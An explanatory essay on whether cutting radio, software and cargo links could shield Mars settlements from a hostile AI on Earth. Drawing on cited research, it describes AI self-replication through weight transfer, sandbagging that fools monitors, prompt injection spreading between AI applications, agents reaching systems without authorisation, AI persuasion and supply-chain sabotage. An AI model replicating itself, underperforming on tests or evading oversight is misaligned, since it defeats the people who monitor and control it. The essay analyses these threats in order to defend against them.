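# Cutting communications with Earth to protect space settlements from hostile AI

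## Why would a settlement cut its links with Earth?

Communication isolation is a proposal to protect a settlement on Mars or farther out from a hostile artificial intelligence (AI) on Earth. The settlement would deliberately cut or restrict the messages, software and cargo that pass between it and Earth, so that the AI could not reach it through them. The idea comes from the study of existential risk, which deals with events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. No settlement exists, so nobody has tried it, and the case for it is mostly argument. The measured part covers how long a signal takes to arrive, how much data a link carries and when the Sun interferes with it.

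A settlement, here, is a lasting human community away from Earth, whether or not it depends on supplies from Earth. A self-sufficient settlement could survive indefinitely without goods, people or information from Earth. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. Mild cases are already familiar, such as a program that finds a way to score well on a task without doing it. The argument for isolation concerns an extreme case, a system capable enough to overpower humanity on Earth. Writers on the subject often call such a system a superintelligence, meaning that it would outperform people at practically all intellectual work.

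An air gap is the absence of any wired or wireless connection between a computer system and outside networks. Communication isolation is broader. A settlement could keep an air gap around its life-support computers and still exchange video messages with Earth on other machines. Importing electronics made on Earth would also break its isolation, even if every radio were off and the air gap were intact.

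### Several worlds as insurance

A common argument for settling other planets is that more inhabited worlds give humanity more chances to survive. Suppose there are $n$ inhabited worlds, and each has a probability $p$ of dying out over some long period, independently of the others. The probability that all of them die out is then $p^n$. With $p = 0.1$ and $n = 5$, this is 0.00001, or 0.001%.

The independence assumption does nearly all the work in this sum. A common-cause risk is a danger that can destroy several settlements through one event. Let $c$ be the probability of an event that destroys all of them. Either it happens, and everyone dies, or it does not, and the settlements can then only fail one by one. The probability that all fail becomes

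$$c + (1 - c)\,p^n$$

With $c = 0.05$ and the other numbers unchanged, the result is 0.0500095, or about 5%. That is some 5,000 times the figure without the common cause, and adding settlements does almost nothing to lower it:

| Number of settlements | All fail, independent risks only | All fail, with a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.095% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.001% |
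| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.000% |

The values of $p$ and $c$ are invented, since nobody has measured either. Whatever their values, the total risk can never fall below $c$, the risk from a common cause, so after the third or fourth settlement only $c$ is worth reducing. Cutting links with Earth is an attempt to reduce the part of $c$ that comes from hostile AI.

In 2012, Elon Musk, who founded the rocket company SpaceX, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, discussed settling Mars and the dangers of AI over lunch at Musk's rocket factory. According to Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, Musk said that settling Mars might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or a collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in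 *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history of the AI companies, report instead that Musk wanted to escape overpopulation and other dangers, and that Hassabis replied that the plan would work so long as superintelligent machines did not follow and destroy humanity on Mars too.

The disagreement about what Musk hoped to escape matters little, because distance would help with all the dangers in both versions. The difference between the two versions of Hassabis's reply matters more, because leaving would help if AI were just another threat to Earth, but not if the machines followed. Both accounts are reconstructions published 11 years after the event. In both, Musk falls silent because the danger had not occurred to him, then invests in DeepMind to keep an eye on it.

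Musk seems to have continued to treat Mars as a refuge from AI. Isaacson writes that in the spring of 2023 Musk speculated about how much time was left to build a sustainable colony there before an AI apocalypse destroyed civilisation on Earth, and concluded that getting to Mars had become "far more pressing". For that plan to work, there must be some reason why the AI would not follow the colonists to Mars.

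The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that settling other planets would do much to protect humanity from AI. In *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk, he sorts dangers by how strongly they are correlated across planets. He considers disease, war and tyranny somewhat correlated, meaning that trouble on one planet makes trouble on another a little more likely. He calls a few dangers "almost completely correlated", giving as examples unaligned AI and vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the physics of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. In the formula, this puts AI risk almost entirely in $c$. Ord concludes that settling space would help against the independent risks but would be far from enough to make humanity safe.

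Ord had written that the insurance argument applies only to statistically independent risks. In a comment on this passage, the forecaster Nuño Sempere replied that the argument also applies to correlated risks, but to a lesser degree, in proportion to the correlation. A second planet therefore still gives some protection against an imperfectly correlated danger, and Sempere's example was tyranny. He is right, but Ord's claim about AI still stands, because a nearly complete correlation leaves almost no protection. The remaining questions are how close to complete the correlation is for AI and whether people in a settlement could reduce it. Ord's passage does not explain how the AI would get from one planet to the next.

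### Rendall's reply to Ord

In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Matthew Rendall (2024) asks how a hostile AI would get from one planet to another. Rendall, a scholar of international relations, wrote the essay mainly to rebut the philosopher David Thorstad, who had argued that settling space is unlikely to reduce extinction risk enough to save the case for prioritizing the far future. Ord's claim about AI, if true, supports Thorstad's pessimism. Rendall accepts that the claim holds for vacuum collapse but denies that it holds for AI.

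Rendall writes that transmitting a misaligned AI to another world requires recipients as well as a sender. A program sent by radio has no effect until someone receives, stores and runs it, and a message has none until someone reads it and acts on it. A collapsing vacuum, by contrast, would destroy a planet whether or not anyone there was listening. Rendall applies the same reasoning to computer viruses and to designer diseases, which could be sent as recipes for someone at the other end to follow.

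This step is close to a plain fact about radio, and it is the firmest part of the argument. But it covers only an AI that travels as information. As one reader pointed out in a comment on the essay, an AI that can send spacecraft could reach the settlement even if it had no receiver. The step also doesn't cover anything already on the settlement's computers when it stops receiving signals. Settlers who brought AI systems from Earth or later built their own could suffer the same catastrophe even with every antenna switched off.

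Many settlements would stay in touch with Earth, but Rendall thinks it improbable that all would. Some groups would have left to get away from Earth's civilisation for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons. Others might have left with the stated aim of preserving humanity from existential risk. He expects many such groups to isolate themselves deliberately and work hard to prevent contact. He gives no data or rate for this. The closest he comes to a number is in the discussion under the essay, where he imagines ten settlements within the solar system and sees "a reasonable chance" that at least some would break off communication and find effective ways to police the break.

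The last step in the argument is that if there were enough settlements, only a minority would have to survive for humanity to have a long future. The standard is the survival of the species, so the argument would offer little comfort to someone who cared mainly about the billions of people on Earth, or about the settlements that kept listening to Earth.

A small extension of the earlier formula shows how the steps depend on one another. Let $r$ be the probability that a given settlement isolates itself, and $q$ the probability that its isolation then fails when the AI on Earth tries to get through. The settlement escapes with probability $r(1-q)$. If the settlements are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of $n$ escapes is

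$$1 - \bigl(1 - r(1-q)\bigr)^n$$

If, again for illustration, each settlement has a 20% chance of isolating itself ($r = 0.2$) and a 50% chance of holding out once it does ($q = 0.5$), then one settlement has a 10% chance of escaping. With ten settlements, the chance that at least one escapes is 65%, and the 5% common-cause risk would shrink to about 1.7%, leaving local disasters aside. Rendall's argument is therefore strongest when there are many settlements. It is much weaker for the first lone settlement on Mars, which would have to rely on its own resolve.

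Rendall concedes that the controls "probably wouldn't be airtight". He notes that even the totalitarian states of the twentieth century could not stop everyone from listening to foreign radio, and that a misaligned superintelligence might be extremely clever at tricking other planets into tuning in. The risk of trickery is more damaging to his argument, because it means the settlements might not fail independently. A radio smuggled into one settlement does not weaken another, but a deception that works on one group of cautious, frightened settlers may well work on the rest. If a single method defeats either all the isolated settlements or none of them, with the same even odds, the chance that at least one of the ten escapes drops from 65% to 45%. Adding more settlements, however many, would not raise that chance above 50%.

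He suggests two ways a settlement might avoid the leaks. Some settlements might have their own superintelligence, which would keep their world cut off from communication. Others might give up modern technology, or lose it in a disaster, and survive for a long time without it. Neither is very reassuring. A settlement that trusts a superintelligence to guard it has to solve the same problem that Earth, in this scenario, has failed to solve. Another reader objected to the second suggestion, arguing that living on another planet probably requires technology at least as advanced as today's. That objection is hard to answer for Mars, where people would need machines to breathe.

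Rendall does not claim to have shown that people ought to settle space, and he allows that trying to do so might create worse dangers than it removes. He establishes only that, for an AI that travels as information, a near-complete correlation between the risks to Earth and to settlements is not inevitable, because it depends on whether people choose to receive transmissions.

### Whether the settlement would come first

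All of this assumes that the settlement exists before the AI does. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the radio astronomer Garrett (2024) thinks the AI will probably come first. He proposes that AI typically destroys civilisations before they spread to several planets, which would explain why we have found no signs of others.

Garrett regards several worlds as insurance against AI, because if one planet fell to a misaligned system, others might survive and "immediately learn from these failures". This treats AI as an independent risk to each planet ($p^n$), whereas Ord puts it under $c$. Garrett assumes that the threat eases once people and AI no longer share the same limited space. He does not discuss a data link between the planets, but survivors would need one to learn immediately from a disaster elsewhere. A settlement that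 had cut its links in time might never find out what had happened on Earth.

Garrett's doubt is about timing, because some predictions put an AI that surpasses human intelligence within a few decades, while a self-sustaining human presence on several planets may take many decades and possibly centuries. AI development depends largely on computation and can help speed itself up, while space travel is limited by energy, materials and the harsh environment. These are forecasts, and Garrett also notes that AI is likely to be a key tool for the breakthroughs that settlement requires, so settlement might catch up somewhat.

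Becoming self-sufficient before cutting links matters more for AI than for other catastrophes. During a pandemic or nuclear winter on Earth, a settlement that still depended on Earth could live on its stores and send people back when conditions improved. A misaligned AI that had taken over Earth would presumably still control the planet when the settlement needed resupply. A settlement that cut its links before it was self-sufficient would therefore have only its stores to live on.

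### The links it would cut

Every Mars mission uses radio to communicate with Earth. Radio signals and laser beams both travel at the speed of light, so the delay is the distance divided by that speed, which is how the NASA study *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions* calculates it. The distance between the planets ranges from 55.7 million to 401.3 million kilometres, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Mars Gets Broadband Connection*. A signal therefore takes between 3.1 and 22.3 minutes one way, and a question and its answer take between 6 and 45 minutes.

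The signal delay between Earth and Mars rules out live conversation, so no human or machine on Earth could control a computer on Mars in real time or respond to a settler's hesitation as it happened. But the delay does not filter what arrives, and a harmful file would do the same damage after taking 20 minutes to reach Mars.

Today, signals to and from Mars often take different paths. NASA's *Telecommunications*, a guide to the Perseverance rover, explains that the rover routinely receives commands directly from Earth (the uplink) on its own steerable dish, in a high-frequency radio band. On the downlink, the rover sends 99.9% of its science data by short-range radio to orbiters passing overhead, which relay it to Earth. Landers rely on orbiters because limits on power and weight allow them only a small transmitter. NASA's *Mars Relay Description* points out that an orbiter is hundreds or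 thousands of kilometres away, while Earth may be 400 million kilometres away.

The Perseverance guide mentions three of these relay satellites, and one of them, NASA's MAVEN, failed to make contact in December 2025 after passing behind the planet. Stahl (2026), in *NASA has lost a spacecraft around Mars. Is MAVEN gone for good?*, reports that NASA considers its recovery very unlikely. With so few relays and ground antennas, cutting the links would be technically easy. However, the settlers could not stop Earth from transmitting. They could only refuse to receive, and anyone with a suitable dish and a radio could end the isolation.

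Downlink capacity has grown a great deal. NASA's *Communications With Earth*, written before the Curiosity rover's launch, gives rates of 500 to 32,000 bits per second for the rover sending directly to Earth and up to 2 million for the rover sending to the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter. The orbiter sends data to Earth at up to 6 million bits per second, according to NASA. An IEEE Spectrum article written before the orbiter entered service expected about that rate when the planets are closest and roughly a tenth of it when they are farthest apart.

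Lasers do much better. According to NASA's review of the results, an experiment aboard its Psyche spacecraft sent video to Earth at 267 million bits per second on 11 December 2023, from 19 million miles (about 31 million kilometres) away. That is nearer than Mars ever gets, but a year later the experiment sent data from 307 million miles (about 494 million kilometres), beyond Mars's greatest distance from Earth. A laser can therefore cover the whole range of distances to Mars, though not at the top speed.

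These figures are all downlink rates, but a settlement would have to guard its uplink. Present missions send commands up and pictures down. A settlement would also want films, medical advice and software from Earth, and its engineers would presumably build the uplink to carry them. An AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up roughly one terabyte. If the uplink had the capacity of today's downlink, sending a file that size would take about 15 days at 6 million bits per second, five months at a tenth of that rate, and a little over eight hours at the laser's best rate. So only a slow link would considerably delay the transfer of a large AI model, and even a slow link would not hold up a short message or a small program.

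Software updates travel over the same radio links, but they change what the receiving machine does. The Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter launched without the ability to relay a landing in near-real time. More than 15 years later, engineers gave it that ability by updating its software and the data systems on the ground, according to NASA. It could then relay Perseverance's landing data in five-second packets with a lag of about 16 seconds. That update was harmless, but it shows how much control over a distant machine an update can give whoever writes it. A settlement that cut off Earth would also have to stop the relay satellites it uses from accepting commands from Earth, or replace them with its own.

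The next generation of links will be harder to keep track of. Most space data now moves over direct connections that an operator sets up between two points. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's protocols, has worked since 1998 on a network for the solar system in which each node stores bundles of data until a path to the next one opens. *Interplanetary Internet* (Smith, 2025) describes an 18-day trial of Spatiam's commercial version on the International Space Station. The company ran more than 95 tests, sending commands, files, audio and video over a network with nodes on the station and on Earth. It designed the system for many separate administrators because it expects companies of all sizes to join the few agencies that now run space communications. A settlement that wanted to isolate itself would then have more operators to shut out. Bundles sent before the cut could also still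 be stored on a satellite and delivered at the next contact.

Mars missions already go through a short isolation about every 26 months, when the Sun passes between Earth and Mars. During this solar conjunction, hot gas from the Sun's outer atmosphere can corrupt radio signals. NASA's 2015 notice *Mars Missions to Pause Commanding in June, Due to Sun* explains that operators stop sending commands because a spacecraft could misinterpret a garbled one, with harmful results. The pause in November 2023 lasted two weeks, and the rovers and orbiters kept collecting limited data, according to NASA. The latest pause ran from 29 December 2025 to 16 January 2026 and covered all of NASA's Mars missions, as Mars Daily's *NASA team presses MAVEN recovery before Mars solar conjunction* reported. It also interrupted the search for the missing MAVEN orbiter. These pauses show that robots with a prepared list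 of tasks can manage for two or three weeks without instructions, but they are very weak evidence about how people would manage, or about isolation lasting years.

Ships are the remaining link and the slowest, since good launch dates to Mars come round on the same cycle of about 26 months. Rendall's point about recipients also applies to ships, because someone has to let a cargo ship land and unload it, just as someone has to switch on a receiver to get a transmission. A single ship could bring more data than years of radio traffic, stored in ordinary equipment such as pumps, medical scanners and spare control boards, all containing software written on Earth. Its passengers would bring their own devices and anything they had been persuaded to believe before they left. Refusing the ship would keep all of that out, but it would also turn away the spare parts and the people on board.

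## How could an AI on Earth do harm through the links?

A hostile AI on Earth could send the settlement a copy of itself, hide harmful code in software that the settlers trust, or talk one of them into helping it. It might not need to send anything, because ships could have delivered AI systems or compromised equipment years earlier. Each route depends on conditions at the settlement, and a slow link hinders some routes far more than others. No AI has attacked a settlement in space, so the evidence comes from tests and break-ins on Earth, where connections are fast and replies don't take 20 minutes.

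### Sending a copy of itself

A trained AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Ordinary software reads the file and does the calculations. To copy itself to Mars, an AI would have to get the file across the link, find computers there powerful enough to run it, and get somebody or something to start it.

The transfer time is simple arithmetic. If a model has $N$ parameters stored at $b$ bytes each, and the link carries $R$ bits per second, the transfer takes

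$$t = \frac{8Nb}{R}$$

seconds. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters at one byte each comes to 8.4 trillion bits, which takes about 97 days at a million bits per second (1 Mbit/s). The table sets this beside some smaller files, at three rates chosen for illustration, the fastest of them well beyond any link to Mars in use today:

| What Earth sends | Size | At 1 kbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s |
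|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model, 1.05 trillion parameters | 1.05 terabytes | 266 years | 97 days | 23 hours |
| AI model, 122 billion parameters | 119 gigabytes | 30 years | 11 days | 2.6 hours |
| Malicious program | 500 kilobytes | 67 minutes | 4 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| Letter of 300 words | 1.8 kilobytes | 14 seconds | 0.01 seconds | under 0.001 seconds |

These times assume that the transfer uses the link's full capacity day and night. If the sender hid the largest model in ordinary traffic and used only 1% of a 1 Mbit/s link, the transfer would take about 27 years. With 1% of a 100 Mbit/s link, it would take 97 days, and the settlers might notice nothing unusual.

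Security specialists on Earth already use this arithmetic in the opposite direction, to stop thieves from copying a model out of a data centre. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where a company keeps its weights, so that a theft would take too long even if nobody noticed it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that a cap on the total amount of data limits theft by any method, since nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes if only 10 gigabytes leave the building. It adds that text generally compresses much better than weights, so a tight cap can still leave room for a good deal of writing. A settlement could cap the data it receives in the same way, which would let letters through but keep large models out.

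The security standard, however, assumes that what must be kept in is much larger than what has to get out. A settlement trying to keep out a large model can likewise assume that the model is much larger than the data it needs to receive. That assumption fails for a 500-kilobyte program, which is smaller than many photographs.

An attacker may be able to shorten the times in the table by compressing the weights before sending them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines this danger for data centres. If compression made the largest file ten times smaller (a figure chosen only for illustration), it would cross a 1 Mbit/s link in under ten days but would still need 27 years at 1 kbit/s.

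Once the file has arrived, it needs a machine to run on. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) reported that AI models could break into test servers, which the researchers had deliberately made easy targets, and set up working copies of a model there. The 122-billion-parameter model in the table comes from this study. It ran on two high-end graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations, and smaller models needed only one. Few internet-facing servers have suitable chips, and Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that are both reachable and open to attack.

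The settlers would decide whether Mars has such machines. A settlement with only simple controllers for its pumps and valves could receive the whole file but couldn't run it. But capable models are getting smaller, as Air and colleagues also point out, and that weakens this protection.

The signal delay makes the last requirement, starting the program, harder to meet. A human or AI intruder on Earth usually tries something, reads the response and tries something else. Each exchange would take 6 to 45 minutes, so a break-in that needed 100 of them would last between 10 hours and three days, and the settlers would have that long to notice it. Christopher Stott, whose company Lonestar plans to store data on and around the Moon, argues in Via Satellite's *Cybersecurity in Space is Hard; In Cislunar Space, it's Really Hard* (2026) that long delays make it impossible to attack a system by repeatedly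 guessing passwords. His reason is that ordinary internet connections time out when replies take too long.

He is right about ordinary internet connections, but a settlement would be unlikely to use them. The same article describes protocols that NASA has developed to keep a network working through long delays and interruptions, and a settlement's engineers would want those for their own purposes. The delay also protects only against an intruder who has to stay on Earth. A small program already running on a settlement computer could probe locally at full speed.

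The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, gave models simplified versions of the tasks that self-replication would involve, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing time from a cloud company. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 such tasks. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

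The UK AI Security Institute nevertheless judged that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing. The models did best at the early steps, getting money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on the new machines and stay there. On Mars, an AI could not rent a computer from a company that sells to strangers, so skill at passing identity checks would help it little, and it would still face the steps at which the models were weakest. The institute had also seen no model try to replicate without prompting.

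Those findings are about a year old, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed incidents in which their AI agents reached external computer systems without authorisation. The conclusion about real-world conditions may therefore need revising for Earth. But the incidents involved fast networks with many powerful computers, so they are weaker evidence about a link with long delays and only a few machines at the far end.

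### Updates and commands from trusted senders

A settlement would presumably run software only from publishers it trusts, and the usual way to identify them is code signing. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the finished program, then uses a secret key to turn that fingerprint into a signature. The customer's computer computes its own fingerprint of the file it received and uses the publisher's public key to check the signature against it. Even a tiny change to the program would change the fingerprint, and the check would fail.

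A successful signature check shows that someone with the secret key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show what the program does. An attacker who changes the program before the publisher signs it, or who takes over the publisher, gets a valid signature on harmful code.

This happened to SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. It was a supply-chain attack, one that reaches its target through software or equipment the target trusts. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), from the United States Government Accountability Office, describes the sequence. Russia's foreign intelligence service entered the company's networks as early as January 2019. From February 2020 it inserted malicious code into a file that SolarWinds then included in its updates, which customers could download from late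 March to early June. Once installed, the code lay dormant for about two weeks, then collected information about the customer's system and contacted servers the attackers controlled.

Checking the signatures would not have exposed the attack, because multiple poisoned updates between March and May 2020 carried a SolarWinds signature, according to the security firm FireEye (Krebs on Security, 2020). Reading the source code would not have helped either. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* explains that the attackers left the stored source code alone and inserted their addition during the automated process that turns source code into a finished program.

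According to GAO, nearly 18,000 customers could have received a malicious update. The attackers used it to break into fewer than 100 of them, including nine US federal agencies, because they were spying and selected their targets. GAO notes that the same access would have allowed far more destructive operations. The low proportion of victims is little reassurance to a settlement, because an AI bent on destruction would have no reason to spare the rest.

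Isolation can help protect a settlement from spying. SolarWinds says that customers who had installed the update on a server without internet access could not have been affected, because the malicious code could not contact its controllers. Code that steals information needs a way to send it out, so a settlement that received updates but sent nothing back would be a poor target for spies. But sabotage doesn't require a return channel. The Stuxnet malware, for example, damaged equipment at an Iranian uranium plant whose control computers had no internet connection.

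The first SolarWinds updates containing malicious code went out in March 2020, and a security firm found evidence of the campaign only in November. A settlement that planned to cut its links at the first sign of trouble on Earth could have been running such an update for about eight months before that sign came. Testing each update on a spare machine for ten days would not have exposed the code, because it stayed inactive for about two weeks.

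SolarWinds revoked the certificate it had used to sign the update on 8 March 2021, so that computers would stop trusting signatures made with it. A settlement that had cut communications in the meantime would not have received the revocation, and its computers would have kept trusting any stored copies of the update.

The company responded by building its software in three separate environments, with different credentials, and comparing the results, so that an attacker would have to corrupt all three in the same way. This is a good defence against an intruder in one company, but it would do little for a settlement if an AI controlled Earth, because the AI would control all three environments, the people who compare the results and the secret key. A valid signature would then confirm only that the update came from Earth, not that it was safe to install.

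Commands can do as much damage as updates. On 24 February 2022, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet service that covers much of Europe. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), they got into the network that operators used to manage the modems and sent genuine management commands to many of them at once, overwriting data the modems needed to connect. The attack hit several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe, and most of the affected modems went offline within about 45 minutes. Aerospace America reports that two independent investigations agreed with Viasat that the attackers had entered remotely.

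Viasat found no evidence that the attackers had tampered with the modems' software or used the normal update process. So this attack, unlike SolarWinds, did not rely on a corrupted update, and checking signatures on updates would not have prevented it. The modems carried out the commands because these came from the system that was supposed to control them. The attack did not damage the satellite.

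Much of the equipment around Mars already works in a similar way. Sam Visner, who chairs an industry group for sharing information about threats to space systems, explains in the Via Satellite article that operators send a Mars rover high-level commands rather than steering it directly, and the rover's computer works out how to carry them out. This makes sense given the delay, but it gives whoever controls the sending station a great deal of power over the machine. The most dangerous systems for a settlement to leave open to instructions from Earth would be its air recyclers and power plants, followed by the relay satellites.

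A settlement would also find it harder to recover. A factory reset could restore the modems, and some recovered after an over-the-air update, but Viasat found that replacing the modem was quickest for many customers. It shipped nearly 30,000 new modems within five weeks. A settlement without spares would have to wait for the next launch date, up to 26 months away.

Settlers might not know that an attack had taken place. In exercises run by Visner's group, participants face an equipment failure on the Moon, perhaps with only a few hours to fix it, and have to decide whether to spend time finding out if it was an attack. People short of air would sensibly repair first and investigate later, but if the failure was deliberate, they might restore the software that had caused it.

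### Persuading a settler

A message can also do harm by changing what a person does. This route requires a reader who can open a connection, run a file or change a decision, but it doesn't require a powerful computer on Mars or a flaw in the software.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) contains the best measurements of how well AI systems persuade. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with an AI system, a human persuader or, for comparison, a chatbot that discussed something neutral. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. In the first three experiments, they rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again.

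The human opponents were well prepared. Some had come through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and others were elite debaters, including four world champions, who had helped choose the topics and had done about eight hours of paid research. The researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000. AI still won against every group:

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
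|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but this coaching did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

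In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. On average, those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the comparison group, while those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. So the AI influenced people's actions as well as their opinions, though the action involved at most £1.

Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length. Normally its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, those who made more checkable claims per conversation were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly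 associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

The experiment can't show whether the communication delay to Mars alone would impose the same handicap, because the researchers limited speed and length together. They attribute the handicap mainly to the limited amount of information, and a delay does not shorten a message. An AI that had to wait 45 minutes for an answer could send a whole book of claims in one message.

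Even a slow link can carry a lot of text. At six bytes a word, a reply of 51 words every 92 seconds is about 27 bits per second. A link of 1 kbit/s is nearly 40 times faster and could carry about 1.8 million words a day, even without compression. A slow radio would therefore not be enough to hold an AI to the pace of a human debater, and a limit on words would be needed.

The experimental chats had a median of six exchanges, which would take between 36 minutes and four and a half hours in signal time between Earth and Mars. The researchers didn't test such long delays, since their software ended a conversation when either side was inactive for four minutes. A settler would have time to think, check a claim or ask a friend between replies. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to find counterarguments. If so, a forced wait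 would help, though nobody has measured how much.

The delay might also help an impostor. In a live video call, a hesitation or a wrong answer about a shared memory can expose a fake. With recorded messages, the impostor has time to prepare a convincing face and a plausible reply, and nobody on Mars would find a long pause suspicious. This is an inference, but it matters because Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their work covers only persuasion by strangers, and messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. An AI in control of Earth could write to settlers in the names of their parents, their doctors or mission control, with years of real correspondence to imitate.

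When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They detected no lasting effect on donations after about four and a half months. If AI persuasion fades in the same way among settlers, cutting the link would gradually undo much of it. However, a settler who has agreed to run a file needs to stay convinced only long enough to run it. The AI could also keep writing while the link stayed open, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

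These findings fall far short of showing that an AI could persuade a frightened person to betray a settlement. The participants were paid volunteers in an online study, discussing policies in which most of them had little at stake, with a partner they had no reason to distrust. The 13-point shift was an average change in their ratings on a 100-point scale. Settlers who had cut themselves off from a hostile AI would be on their guard, which should make them somewhat harder to persuade, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive.

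The risk may be greater than these experiments suggest, for two reasons. The UK AI Security Institute found that larger models are more persuasive and that training models specifically to persuade has an even larger effect, so more persuasive systems than the ones tested are probably possible. An attacker also may need to persuade only one settler, rather than the average settler. If each of 1,000 settlers had one chance in 1,000 of giving way, independently of the others, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. How much harm that person could do would depend on how the settlement divided up access to its radios and computers.

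### AI that the settlers brought with them

The remaining danger could persist after the settlers cut the link, because it involves AI already running in the settlement. A settlement on Mars would depend on automation, and current plans assume that much of it will be AI. An appendix to the National Academies' *A Science Strategy for the Human Exploration of Mars* (2026) suggests that AI agents could serve astronauts as a virtual support team, with possible jobs including predictive maintenance, resource tracking, health monitoring, communication and mission planning. The appendix predicts that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, will be able to run on local computers, and that suitable radiation-hardened chips will probably follow with enough investment.

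The communication delay is a good reason to run AI models in a settlement. If a doctor on Earth can't answer for 45 minutes, a local medical model is valuable, and it would be even more valuable if the settlement had stopped talking to Earth. But a settlement with such models would have most of what an AI on Earth needs to copy itself there. The ship would have brought the largest files, and the settlers would have installed powerful processors and started the programs themselves.

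The strategy also describes robots that astronauts would train on Mars for tasks that are hard to simulate on Earth. Developers on Earth would build and improve the models, then upload them so the robots could keep working after the crew left. The National Academies wrote this plan for exploration crews who return home, not for settlers facing a hostile Earth. But if settlers adopted the practice, they would routinely receive new AI models from Earth, and each one would deserve at least as much suspicion as a SolarWinds update.

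An AI system in a settlement could be dangerous even if nobody had tampered with it. If the AI that overpowered Earth had gone wrong because of how its developers trained it, a model of theirs that reached Mars a few years earlier might have the same fault. The model on Mars would probably be weaker, since it would have far fewer processors to run on, but it wouldn't have to be nearly as capable to do terrible damage. Overpowering billions of people on Earth is presumably very hard, while a system that already manages the air supply of a few hundred people would have to do much less to harm them.

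Testing the system before relying on it would help, but a model might sandbag, or deliberately do worse in a test than it could. The UK AI Security Institute found that models can do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors, which become less accurate as tasks get more complex. In more than 2,700 records of past tests, the institute found no model that had reasoned openly about underperforming without being told to. This is reassuring about present systems, but the institute acknowledges that its monitors may have missed some cases. A settlement would have to judge whether a model was sandbagging with fewer specialists, and with tests that had probably come from Earth too.

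A dishonest AI could still do harm through an honest local one. A settlement's assistant might read incoming mail to translate, sort or summarise it, and language models sometimes follow instructions in the text they process. Air and colleagues mention a 2024 experiment in which other researchers created a piece of text that spread from one AI application to another this way. The sender doesn't have to transmit a model, because the settlement already has one, and the message can be short enough to cross the slowest link in seconds.

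Even a few bits might be useful to a sender. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a safety arrangement in which a powerful model stays locked in a data centre and gives only very short answers to questions from a weaker model outside, which then writes the full text. The aim is to get the benefit of the powerful model while letting almost no data out. This suggests that if a Mars settlement's own AI took advice from a much stronger one on Earth, it could come under the stronger AI's influence through messages too small for any bandwidth limit to stop.

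Equipment raises the same problem even without any AI on Mars. GAO warns that threats can enter while hardware is being manufactured, assembled or distributed. Buyers on Earth often can't tell that something is wrong. In the 2018 fiscal year, US customs officers seized 213 shipments of computer networking equipment with counterfeit trademarks, worth nearly $15.5 million at list prices. Counterfeiters want money and seldom intend sabotage, but those shipments show how easily equipment can pass for something it is not. A settlement would import thousands of kinds of parts, many containing chips that nobody on Mars could examine in detail.

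Cutting the link would stop such equipment from receiving new orders, but it would not affect a part built to fail on a certain date or to act when signals from Earth cease. Many probes already carry a timer that restarts whenever a command arrives. If the timer runs out, the probe switches to a spare receiver in case the first has failed. A saboteur could use the same kind of timer to make a machine do harm once Earth had been silent for long enough. To rule that out, the settlers would have to inspect the machine before they cut the link, or replace it with one they had built themselves.

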